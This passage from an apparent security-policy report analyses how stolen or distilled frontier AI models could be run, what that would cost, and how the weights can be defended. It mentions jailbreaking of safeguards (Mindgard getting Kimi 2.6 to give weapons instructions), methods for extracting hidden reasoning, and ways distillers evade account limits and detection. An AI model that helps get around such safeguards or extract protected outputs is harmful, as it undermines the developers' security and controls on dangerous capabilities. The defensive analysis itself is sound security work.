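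How much this matters depends on how unusual the model is. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes how engineers adapted SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, to run Kimi K3. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, closely resembled models that SGLang could already run, so most of the program worked unchanged. Kimi K3 differed in several ways at once, including how it keeps track of earlier text, and "most of a serving stack's assumptions break somewhere". Developers of closed models rarely publish their designs, so outsiders can't tell which of these cases a thief would face.

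A wrong guess about the design can also be hard to notice. In an early version of LMSYS's code for speeding up Kimi K3, one formula differed slightly from the correct one. The answers all looked right, but the model's internal record of the text slowly became inaccurate. A thief who made a similar mistake might have a model that handled short questions well but failed at long tasks.

The tokenizer turns text into numbered tokens and turns the model's output back into text. The model learned one particular numbering, so a different tokenizer would produce nonsense. Some closed developers publish their tokenizers. Others keep them private, but a tokenizer takes up only a few megabytes, and the settings are small too, so an egress limit designed for terabytes of weights wouldn't stop a thief from copying them out. A server has to load all of these files to run the model, so an intruder who reaches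 the weights there will probably find the rest too. The NovelAI thief got the company's source code and weights in the same break-in.

### Serving software and engineers

Leading developers write much of their own serving software, which runs a model and handles requests, but anyone can download open-source options such as SGLang or its main alternative, vLLM.

Both programs could run Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, the day Moonshot released the weights. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives a single command for starting the model on eight NVIDIA B300 or eight AMD MI355X GPUs. AMD (2026) published its own tested setup for eight MI355X GPUs the same day, which uses different software. When DeepSeek released its 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 Pro in April, NVIDIA reported that instructions for both open-source programs were also ready on the first day, including setups with more than 100 GPUs.

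These same-day launches took a lot of preparation. In a preview published five days before Kimi K3's release, the vLLM team (2026) thanked Moonshot for sharing details of the architecture in advance, contributing the first version of the code, and helping to check the results. NVIDIA and AMD wrote software for their own chips. A few approved partners tested the whole system before the public got it. The vLLM team had also persuaded Moonshot to announce the model first and release the weights later, so that engineers had time to work with a final version.

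A thief would get none of this help unless they also stole the developer's serving code. They couldn't ask the model's designers why an answer looked wrong, and asking a chipmaker for help with an unreleased model might expose the theft. Kimi K3 is therefore the best case, and a thief with an equally unusual model would probably take longer.

But much of the work on Kimi K3 was meant to make it faster, and a thief with a small group of users may be able to skip that work and still have a useful model. LMSYS's first working version wrote about 44 tokens a second for a single user, and 15 rounds of improvements raised this to about 113. The vLLM team got from 118 to 370 tokens a second by training a small model to draft tokens for the large one to check. Even LMSYS's first version, at about 33 words a second, wrote eight times as fast as someone reads at 250 words a minute.

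The engineers who do this work are expensive, but their skills aren't secret. Each large open-weight release gives more people experience running such models, and both projects publish their code. A state or a technology company could assign experienced staff to a stolen model. A criminal group might have more trouble finding people both able and willing to do the work.

### Tools and instructions for agents

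A model can write a command, but other software has to run it and return the result. An agent therefore needs a program that connects the model to files, websites or other tools, along with instructions for using them.

During training, a model learns a format for requesting tools. Kimi K3 uses special tokens to separate its reasoning, its answer and its tool requests. According to the vLLM team, Moonshot wrote a program to arrange each prompt, whereas most developers use a simple text template. The team had to reproduce that arrangement and add code to separate the parts of the model's output. A thief who didn't know a closed model's format could probably hold a conversation with it, but the model might use tools unreliably.

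The other parts are easier to replace. Open-source agent programs exist, and some developers give customers agent software to run on their own computers, where anyone can study it. It is less clear how much ability a stolen model would lose without the developer's private tools. The loss would probably matter more to a thief who wanted the model to work alone for hours than to one who wanted it to answer questions.

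### Two scales of use

The smallest useful setup runs one copy of the model, which often fits on one server. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Thinking* lists eight H200s or eight H20s for a trillion-parameter model from 2025. The H20 is a weaker chip that NVIDIA designed for sale in China under American export rules, so those rules didn't put a model of this size out of reach. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* lists eight of the newer B200s for running that model with its full context of a million tokens. On H200s, limited memory caps each conversation at about 86,000 tokens.

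Developers often recommend much more hardware than the minimum. Moonshot suggests 64 or more accelerators for Kimi K3, according to the cloud company Spheron, though eight of the largest are enough to run it. The larger number makes sense for a company with many customers.

SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* provides figures for estimating the cost. In a test with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request, each GPU handled 1,599 tokens a second while every user received 50 tokens a second. The cost of a million tokens is:

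cost per million tokens = price per GPU-hour × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)

At the lowest price in SemiAnalysis' cost model, $1.73 per GPU-hour, this comes to $0.30. Advertised prices are higher. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $5.45 per GPU-hour in November 2026 for a group of recent chips that includes the B200. At that price, a million tokens cost $0.95. The group also includes a cheaper consumer graphics card, so a B200 may well cost more than the median. Both results are well below RAND's 2024 estimate, which works out at up to $5 per million tokens. However, RAND and SemiAnalysis looked at different models, and most of the tokens in SemiAnalysis' test were input, which is cheaper to process than output.

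The table compares one replica with a service for 10 million people who each make ten such requests a day. It assumes the thief rents the hardware all year and matches SemiAnalysis' speed.

| | One replica for a small group | Service for 10 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens a day | Up to 1.1 billion | 900 billion |
| GPUs | 8 | About 6,500 on average |
| Cost a day | $330 to $1,050 | $270,000 to $850,000 |
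| Cost a year | $120,000 to $380,000 | $99 million to $310 million |

One replica could answer about 28 people at once, which is enough for a much larger group if they use it at different times. At the higher price, RAND's $10,000 budget for an OC2 attacker would cover more than nine days of running it, and the $1 million budget for an OC3 attacker would cover over two and a half years. These budgets are for the theft itself, so the comparison shows only that running the model needn't cost more than stealing it. Many criminal groups, companies and governments could afford one server, and some criminals could avoid the bill by hijacking somebody else's cloud account.

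The estimate for the large service could easily be too high. DeepSeek handled 776 billion tokens a day in early 2025 with only about 1,800 accelerators, although its models were less than half the size of V4 Pro. Better software also helps. SemiAnalysis measured 2,742 tokens a second per GPU in another setup, which would cut the number of GPUs from 6,500 to 3,800. But the service would need spare capacity for busy hours, and the table leaves out customer support, security and most of the staff.

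Even a few thousand GPUs are hard to get. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster to trying to buy drugs. Anyone selling access to a stolen model would also have to attract millions of customers without revealing where the model came from. Users recognised the leaked Mistral model Miqu from its answers, and a developer could sue a company that openly sold its model. Only a few technology companies and states have both the hardware and enough protection from foreign courts to run such a service for long. A company that only wants a strong model to sell can download Kimi K3 instead of stealing one.

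High serving costs therefore give some protection against a commercial rival, but very little against a group that wants to use the model for hacking or weapons research, because one replica can generate more than 120 million tokens a day, far more than a small team could read.

### How quickly a stolen model loses its lead

A stolen model is most valuable while it is better than anything the thief could get legally. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into one index and tracks which model leads. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models had taken the lead by June 2026. Of these, OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days, and the median was about seven weeks. Epoch counts even a tiny improvement as a new lead, so the order at the top changes somewhat faster than the models' real abilities do.

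A stolen model may still be useful to a thief after it stops being the best, as long as it's better than the free alternatives. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI separately found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. A Chinese laboratory that stole the best American model on the day of its release might therefore gain about seven months, less the time it took to copy the model and get it running.

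The same reasoning applies to any thief:

useful lead = lag of the alternatives + time stolen before release − time to copy − time to set up

Suppose the best alternative is 120 days behind, the thief starts copying on the day of release, and setting up the model takes 30 days. At 1 megabit per second, copying the 1-terabyte model in the earlier examples takes 93 days, so the thief has no lead left by the time the model is running. If the thief first compresses the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter, copying takes 13 days and the lead lasts 77 days. Starting to copy three months before the release would give the thief about 90 more days in either case.

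By delaying the thief, an egress limit can reduce the value of a theft even if nobody detects it. A delay of a few months may be enough to protect a commercial lead. But this depends on other developers continuing to release strong open-weight models, and four months is an average that could change.

Dangerous capabilities can stay valuable much longer. A model good enough to help someone make a biological weapon will still be good enough after better models appear. Hacking skills probably lose value faster, because software makers fix the flaws that such models find, but many organisations install the fixes late or never. The model's built-in safeguards may not delay a thief for long. CBS News reports that the security company Mindgard took a week to get around the safeguards of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6, after which the model produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical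 weapons.

If an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability is released four months after the theft, the theft has mainly brought the danger forward by four months. The theft matters for much longer if developers agree not to release such models, because the stolen copy may be the only one outside their control.

A stolen model can also be a base for further training. By the day of Kimi K3's release, LMSYS had trained it further in a 12-hour run using low-rank adaptation, which shows that people outside Moonshot could train a model of this size almost immediately. On AIME-2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the model went from 13 correct answers to 23. The starting score is surprisingly low for such a strong model, perhaps because of the test's settings, so the run isn't good evidence of how much further training can improve it.

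A laboratory could build on a stolen model in this way until it had trained something better itself. It might also learn some of the developer's methods from the weights. The theft could therefore remain useful for years after the model had lost its lead, though the laboratory would need far more computing power and expertise than the group with one server.

### Tying weights to particular hardware

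A developer could turn some of these needs into protection by making the weights depend on something a thief can't copy. The architecture and tokenizer are poor choices, because they're small and many employees use them. A chip is more promising, since nobody can send one over a network.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three ways to tie weights to hardware. The most familiar is to encrypt the weights so that only authorised hardware can use them, as confidential computing does. Another uses tiny manufacturing differences between chips to make the model run correctly only on one particular chip. The most extreme is to build the weights permanently into a chip's transistors, as the company Taalas does, making each chip for a single model. Its chips generate about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as fast as a GPU.

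*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) describes "soft" locks, which make a model run more slowly on unauthorised hardware, and "hard" locks, which use a hardware fingerprint to tie the model to particular machines. A soft lock might discourage a company that wanted to sell access to a stolen model, but it would hinder a group with one server and plenty of time much less.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLA*, designed a hard lock that is meant to work even if the attacker has every weight and knows the architecture. In one part of the model, the software multiplies a list of intermediate values, a, by a table of weights, W. The owner chooses a secret way of shuffling the list, K, and replaces W with a version that only works with shuffled values:

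a × K × (Kᵀ × W) = a × W

The file contains only the combined table Kᵀ × W. The accelerator holds K as a secret key and uses it to shuffle the values as it runs the model, and Kᵀ reverses the shuffle. On an accelerator without the key, the values arrive in the wrong order and the answers become much worse.

Large models can tolerate a lot of damage. Li and colleagues cite a finding that removing a quarter of the layers from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model lowered its performance only slightly, so shuffling values at random might hardly affect the answers. They therefore take the few values with the greatest influence, mix them together, and then shuffle them. The mixing makes every part of the key matter about equally. Otherwise an attacker could find the most important parts by trial and error and ignore the rest.

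Li and colleagues report that the lock resisted many attempts to work out the key by comparing a locked model's answers with those of a working copy. With a 7,168-bit key, the lock added less than 0.1 percent to the computation, far less than the slowdowns measured for confidential computing on some models. But today's accelerators don't contain the circuit it needs, so a developer would have to persuade a chipmaker to add one.

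The result also depends on assumptions that may not hold against a state. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker can't read the key from the chip and has only a small part of the training data. But Chuang's team recovered a different kind of secret key from Intel processors, and a rival laboratory would have plenty of data of its own. With that data, it might be able to retrain the only layer the lock affects and keep the rest.

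Similar methods have known weaknesses. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) examined schemes that disguise weights with mathematical operations before an untrusted processor uses them. It found that part of the original structure remains visible no matter how the owner combines those operations.

Even a perfect lock protects only the copies that have it. Training produces unlocked weights, and researchers who change the model usually need a version they can edit. A thief would look for an unlocked copy. Building the weights into a chip doesn't protect those copies, and the chip's designers need a copy too. Someone could also steal the chip and have a working model. The developer can't update such a chip, a serious drawback when another model usually takes the lead within a few months. Locks like these are more useful for finished models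 on customers' premises or personal devices, where the developer can't control physical access and doesn't need to change the weights every day.

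## Model outputs as a partial substitute for the weights

The developer of a commercial model can keep the weights on locked hardware behind a strict egress limit, but it earns money by sending out the model's answers, and a rival can train its own model on them. Training a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model is called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation becomes a security problem when a company uses someone else's model as the teacher without permission.

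A distiller can collect the outputs it needs through an ordinary customer account, without breaking in. But the result is a different model with some of the original model's abilities, and the distiller has to supply a model to train, the hardware and the engineers.

### What the student learns from

In the original method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. For each token, training lowers this loss:

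loss = −Σ pᵢ × log qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i, and qᵢ is the student's. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that customers of a commercial model can't use this method, because the developer doesn't give them the necessary probabilities. They receive only text, so they train the student to predict that text. If the teacher wrote token c, the loss is:

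loss = −log q_c

Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 60 percent to "quick" and 30 percent to "fast". The original method gives the student both numbers, but a written answer contains only one of the words. The student needs many answers to learn the proportions, which is one reason distillers collect so many.

### Why this doesn't recover the weights

Researchers have also used queries to work out a model's actual weights, which is much harder. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues did this to simple models that companies offered through online services. One type, logistic regression, multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds a constant b, and turns the total into a probability p. Anyone who sees p can reverse the last step:

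ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Each query gives one equation, so 101 suitable queries are enough to find the 100 weights and the constant of a model with 100 inputs.

The equations are more complex for a network with several layers. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered a network with 100,000 parameters almost exactly, using about 3 million queries. A trillion-parameter model is 10 million times as large. Carlini also led the 2024 attack on OpenAI's models, which recovered only their last layer. No published attack appears to have recovered a whole large language model.

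Text alone also reveals the weights slowly. Each token carries at most about 17 bits of information, so learning the 8 trillion bits in a 1-terabyte model would take at least 480 billion tokens. Real text carries far less information per token, which makes the minimum many times higher, and nobody knows how to solve for the weights even with that much text. A distiller avoids this problem by accepting different weights that produce similar answers.

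### Why developers hide a model's reasoning

Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, is usually more useful to a distiller than the answer. The answer to a mathematics problem may be three tokens long and doesn't show how to solve it. A trace of 5,000 tokens contains the approaches the teacher tried, the mistakes it caught and the checks it made. A student can learn those steps and use them on other problems.

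To make distillation harder, developers often hide a model's reasoning trace or show customers only a summary. According to Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting around its protections to obtain hidden reasoning, and fear of distillation was probably why Google stopped showing the full reasoning of its Gemini models. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning and has Claude summarise it, which makes a transcript less useful for training. A summary also gives customers less to check when an answer looks wrong.

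Hiding the reasoning trace hasn't always worked. *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a laboratory that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different method for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that let researchers move reasoning traces between models.

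### The campaigns that American developers allege

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that hide where requests come from. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes the campaigns to the companies with "high confidence", based on IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases confirmation from other companies. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff.

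That month, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Wildeford and Bearman write in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that Google also published evidence of such campaigns.

Anthropic's later figures are much higher. In June it accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic's September report covers seven Chinese companies.

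| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
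| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given | |
| SenseTime | None | No count given | |

These counts don't measure how much training data each company obtained. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models'. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training and used the others only to answer customers.

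Anthropic can see who uses its service, so it is well placed to detect a campaign. But outsiders can't check its attributions without the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports the export controls that restrict their access to chips. It has better evidence for the number of exchanges than for what the companies did with them.

### The official warning and China's response

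The US government made similar accusations in an April memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He described coordinated campaigns using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation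 the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement" to it.

The advisory lists the American models that some of the companies allegedly used. It alleges, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train the open-weight Kimi K3. If that's right, people who never had an account with a closed model's developer already have access to some of that model's abilities.

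Parts of these lists are hard to accept as written. The agencies include GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, so Moonshot didn't need to evade any restrictions to learn from it. These problems don't disprove the main accusation, which agrees with what the developers had reported, but they are a reason not to treat each entry as established.

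China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day as baseless. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry said that distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and that American developers have themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the US used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state newspaper Global Times, objected that the advisory contained no evidence.

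The companies have said much less. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report Broadband Breakfast published as *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Alibaba also didn't immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

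The ministry is right that distillation is common on both sides. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a press report that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. But Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, while the American complaint is mainly about false accounts and hidden reasoning. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert proposes calling this conduct jailbreaking or abuse so that people don't confuse it with an ordinary research method.

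### How much of a model's value gets out

Early experiments suggested that imitating a strong model's outputs was a poor substitute for having the model itself. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. People who compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's were impressed at first, but the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. On tasks that the training examples didn't cover well, the training closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT.

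DeepSeek got much better results in 2025 with reasoning traces. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model, and most of the examples included reasoning. The resulting model scored 72.6 percent on the AIME-2024 mathematics problems, compared with 79.8 percent for R1, which is about 20 times as large. DeepSeek also trained the same Qwen model without R1's outputs, using large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at problems. That version scored only 47 percent.

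The student also did much better than the version without a teacher on a programming test, scoring 57.2 percent against 40.2. R1 scored 65.9. This experiment probably shows distillation at its most effective, because DeepSeek owned the teacher and could use all its reasoning. Software can also check answers in mathematics and programming, so bad examples are easy to discard. An outsider who sees only part of the teacher's reasoning and trains on a broader set of tasks should expect weaker results.

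Anthropic reports that distillation in its own research significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. The teacher's safeguards don't carry over to the student. If these findings hold up, blocking answers on dangerous subjects isn't enough to keep the underlying ability from spreading. But Anthropic's report gives no scores or experimental details, so others can't yet judge how large the effect is.

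The volume of data is only a rough guide to its value. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February. He thought this could noticeably improve a model, since Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for a comparable stage of training and ten times as much would be reasonable. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 75 times as much as Olmo 3 used. Alibaba probably had more data than it could use for this stage of training, so the quality of the examples would have mattered more than their number.

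Using the examples well is also difficult. Lambert notes that a stronger teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. Reinforcement learning, now much of the work of training a leading model, also needs attempts by the student itself. The distiller has to generate those on its own processors, and generating them accounts for most of the computing. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, acknowledges the same limits but still argues for government action.

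A teacher model can still help with reinforcement learning when the student model makes its own attempts. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and that distillers also use Claude to write training tasks. Good tasks and reliable grades are expensive to produce, so this may save a laboratory a lot of effort even though it has to do the rest of the training itself.

### Does distillation explain how quickly rivals catch up?

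Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, and distillation may be one reason. The agencies and Anthropic attribute much of the Chinese companies' progress to distillation. The agencies also call the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3 misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained through distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers keep the gains they make each time they distil a new generation of American models.

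Lambert doubts that distillation is a crucial factor. He thinks Chinese laboratories have excellent reinforcement learning systems and about the same access to talent as American ones. He also thinks they use other companies' models partly because they can't get enough chips. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they impose new restrictions.

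Epoch AI's four-month figure doesn't show how much copying helped. The lag could be the time a laboratory needs to collect its teacher's answers and train on them, or the laboratory could have copied nothing and simply be a little slower. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the American data, as DeepSeek did with its own teacher. The companies that could do this with Claude or GPT data have no reason to publish the results.

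Distillers may also be able to overtake their teachers, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed in September that China never could. A student model can combine what it learns from several teachers with its own training. According to Lambert, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was at one point ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well.

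Distillation probably gives a company that can already train large models a valuable part of what the weights contain, especially in coding and mathematics. It is much less useful to a criminal group with one server, which would need a base model and a training team before it could use the model's outputs. Such a group is more likely to benefit indirectly, by downloading an open-weight model that someone else has distilled.

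### Defending answers and defending weights

Almost nobody needs to read the weights, so a developer can treat any attempt to copy them as suspicious. Answers are meant for strangers, and a distiller's requests can look like anyone else's. The two sets of defences therefore differ even where they seem similar:

| Defence against distillation | How distillers get around it | Closest defence for weights |
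|---|---|---|
| Verify customers' identity and ban suspicious accounts | False identities, resellers, transcripts bought from others | Security keys and a second person's approval |
| Limit how much each account can use | Thousands of accounts | A cap on all data leaving the site |
| Hide or summarise reasoning | Tricks that extract it, or training on final answers | Restricted interfaces |
| Give suspected distillers altered or weaker answers | Quality checks that reveal the change | Changes to the weights that make them harder to compress |

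Per-account usage limits can't easily stop large-scale collection of a model's outputs. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. With a limit of 100 a day, it would have needed nearly 30,000 accounts to keep up that rate. That is possible, since Anthropic once found a single reseller running more than 20,000 at the same time. The limit would also have cut off genuine customers whose AI agents send hundreds of requests a day.

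A cap on total output doesn't help either, because any cap high enough for customers' normal use would also allow distillation. At 2 bytes per token, Alibaba's exchanges would total 3 to 7.6 terabytes over three months. That is several times the size of a 1-terabyte model, but OpenAI's developer interface probably sends out about that much in one or two days.

Developers can look for patterns in account activity instead. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs from the advisory, such as accounts that are active around the clock, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic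 to the new model within 24 hours, whereas a thief who had stolen the old model's weights would have had to break in again to get the new ones.

Late detection also does more harm when the thief is collecting answers instead of weights. A thief who has copied only half the weights can't run the model, but a distiller who loses its accounts halfway can still train on the half of the examples it has collected. The first examples of a skill usually improve a student model more than later ones, so that half may be more useful than the half the developer kept from being collected.

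The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers and secretly routing their requests to less capable models. This could spoil the distillers' training data, but a customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers without explanation. The agencies also warn that distillers test for such countermeasures.

None of these measures stops someone from buying old conversations. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from services that gave people access to Claude and logged their conversations. The people who asked the questions may have been ordinary users, and Anthropic never dealt with the buyer. Lambert concludes that fully restricting distillation seems almost impossible. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubts that the US government's plan will worry Chinese laboratories much.

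Better weight security could make distillation more attractive. A laboratory that wants a rival's abilities can steal the weights or collect the model's answers to train on, and protecting the weights makes only the theft harder. Anthropic saw distillers make a similar choice between models. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable 5, gave up when the safeguards degraded its results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

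Hiding more of a model's reasoning can make its weights more valuable to steal, because a thief who runs the model can read all of its reasoning and generate unlimited training examples. Developers who restrict a model's outputs therefore still need to protect its weights.

A developer can prevent most copying through outputs by not offering a model to the public. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. But withholding a model also means giving up most of the income from it, and Lambert doubts that any leading developer will soon stop selling API access.

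## Checkpoints, smaller versions and training material

A company that trains a model holds valuable material besides the final weights, even if no customer can use the model. Training software saves unfinished versions, and engineers make compressed copies and smaller models. The company also keeps the examples, practice tasks and scoring programs it used to improve the model. A thief who can't get the final weights may steal some of this instead.

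### How large each item is

A checkpoint that lets training resume is much larger than the weights that serve customers. Training software usually keeps each parameter in 32 bits, because shorter formats would round small changes away. Adam, a widely used method for deciding how far to move each weight, also stores two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. Engineers call these averages the optimizer state. For a trillion parameters at 4 bytes per number, a full checkpoint takes:

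1 trillion × (4 + 4 + 4) bytes = 12 terabytes

The same model fills 1 terabyte at 8 bits per parameter. In NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, every 16 parameters share a scaling factor (*ReSET*, 2026). The factor takes 8 bits, so each parameter needs 4.5 bits on average and the file is about 563 gigabytes.

An adapter is a small set of numbers, such as the corrections in low-rank adaptation, that changes how an existing model behaves. Suppose the model has 100 layers and engineers correct four tables in each, using 320,000 numbers per table as in the earlier example. The adapter then holds 128 million numbers, or 256 megabytes at 2 bytes each.

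| Item | Size | Compared with the served weights | Time to send at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training checkpoint | 12 terabytes | 12 times | 3 years |
| Served weights at 8 bits | 1 terabyte | Equal | 93 days |
| 4-bit version | 563 gigabytes | 56 percent | 52 days |
| Smaller model, 32 billion parameters at 8 bits | 32 gigabytes | 3 percent | 3 days |
| 800,000 training examples | 8 gigabytes | 0.8 percent | 18 hours |
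| 25,000 practice tasks with scoring programs | 2.5 gigabytes | 0.25 percent | 6 hours |
| Adapter | 256 megabytes | 0.03 percent | 34 minutes |

This estimate assumes that each training example is 5,000 tokens long, at 2 bytes per token, and that each practice task takes up 100 kilobytes. The task size excludes the public software the tasks run on, since a thief could download it.

The size of the full checkpoint gives it little extra protection. A thief can leave the optimizer state behind and round the weights to 8 bits, which brings the file back to 1 terabyte.

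The smallest files aren't always the least valuable, either. The adapter does nothing without the base model it was made for. The practice tasks are only about ten times as large as the adapter, but might cost a developer $5 million to $50 million to buy.

### What an unfinished model is worth

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes in unusual detail how many checkpoints training produces. The team saved its 375-billion-parameter model about every 250 steps, or roughly 1,800 times, during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It deleted older checkpoints over time but usually kept one for every 5,000 steps, about 90 in all. An automatic job also copied completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage.

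The K2 Team planned to publish everything, so it had no reason to hide its checkpoints. A closed developer may guard its own much better, but it has to recover from the same kinds of hardware failure, so it probably saves checkpoints about as often.

A model improves quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The Chinchilla study of 2022 fitted this formula to the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

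loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The formula gives a loss of 1.81 for a model with a trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, 1.83 with half the tokens and 1.88 with a tenth of them. The second half of the run therefore lowers the loss by only about 1 percent. These figures make a half-trained model look better than it is. A small difference in loss can mean a large difference on hard problems, and the formula comes from much smaller models. It also describes completed runs, whereas a checkpoint from the middle of a run usually needs some further training with smaller steps to perform its best. The K2 Team replaced part of that process by averaging its last few checkpoints, but a thief would have to steal several to do the same.

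In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues tested how early a checkpoint becomes useful. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved along the way. For the checkpoint saved after 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the score on school mathematics problems from about 2 percent to about 18 percent. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as the usual method of training on worked solutions first.

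The results were weaker on competition problems. Some runs from the earliest checkpoints also failed to improve, and the 18 percent figure excludes them. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning helped most when pre-training had given a model some experience of difficult problems, but not too much. An early checkpoint of a leading model may therefore be a good starting point, but only for someone able to continue its training.

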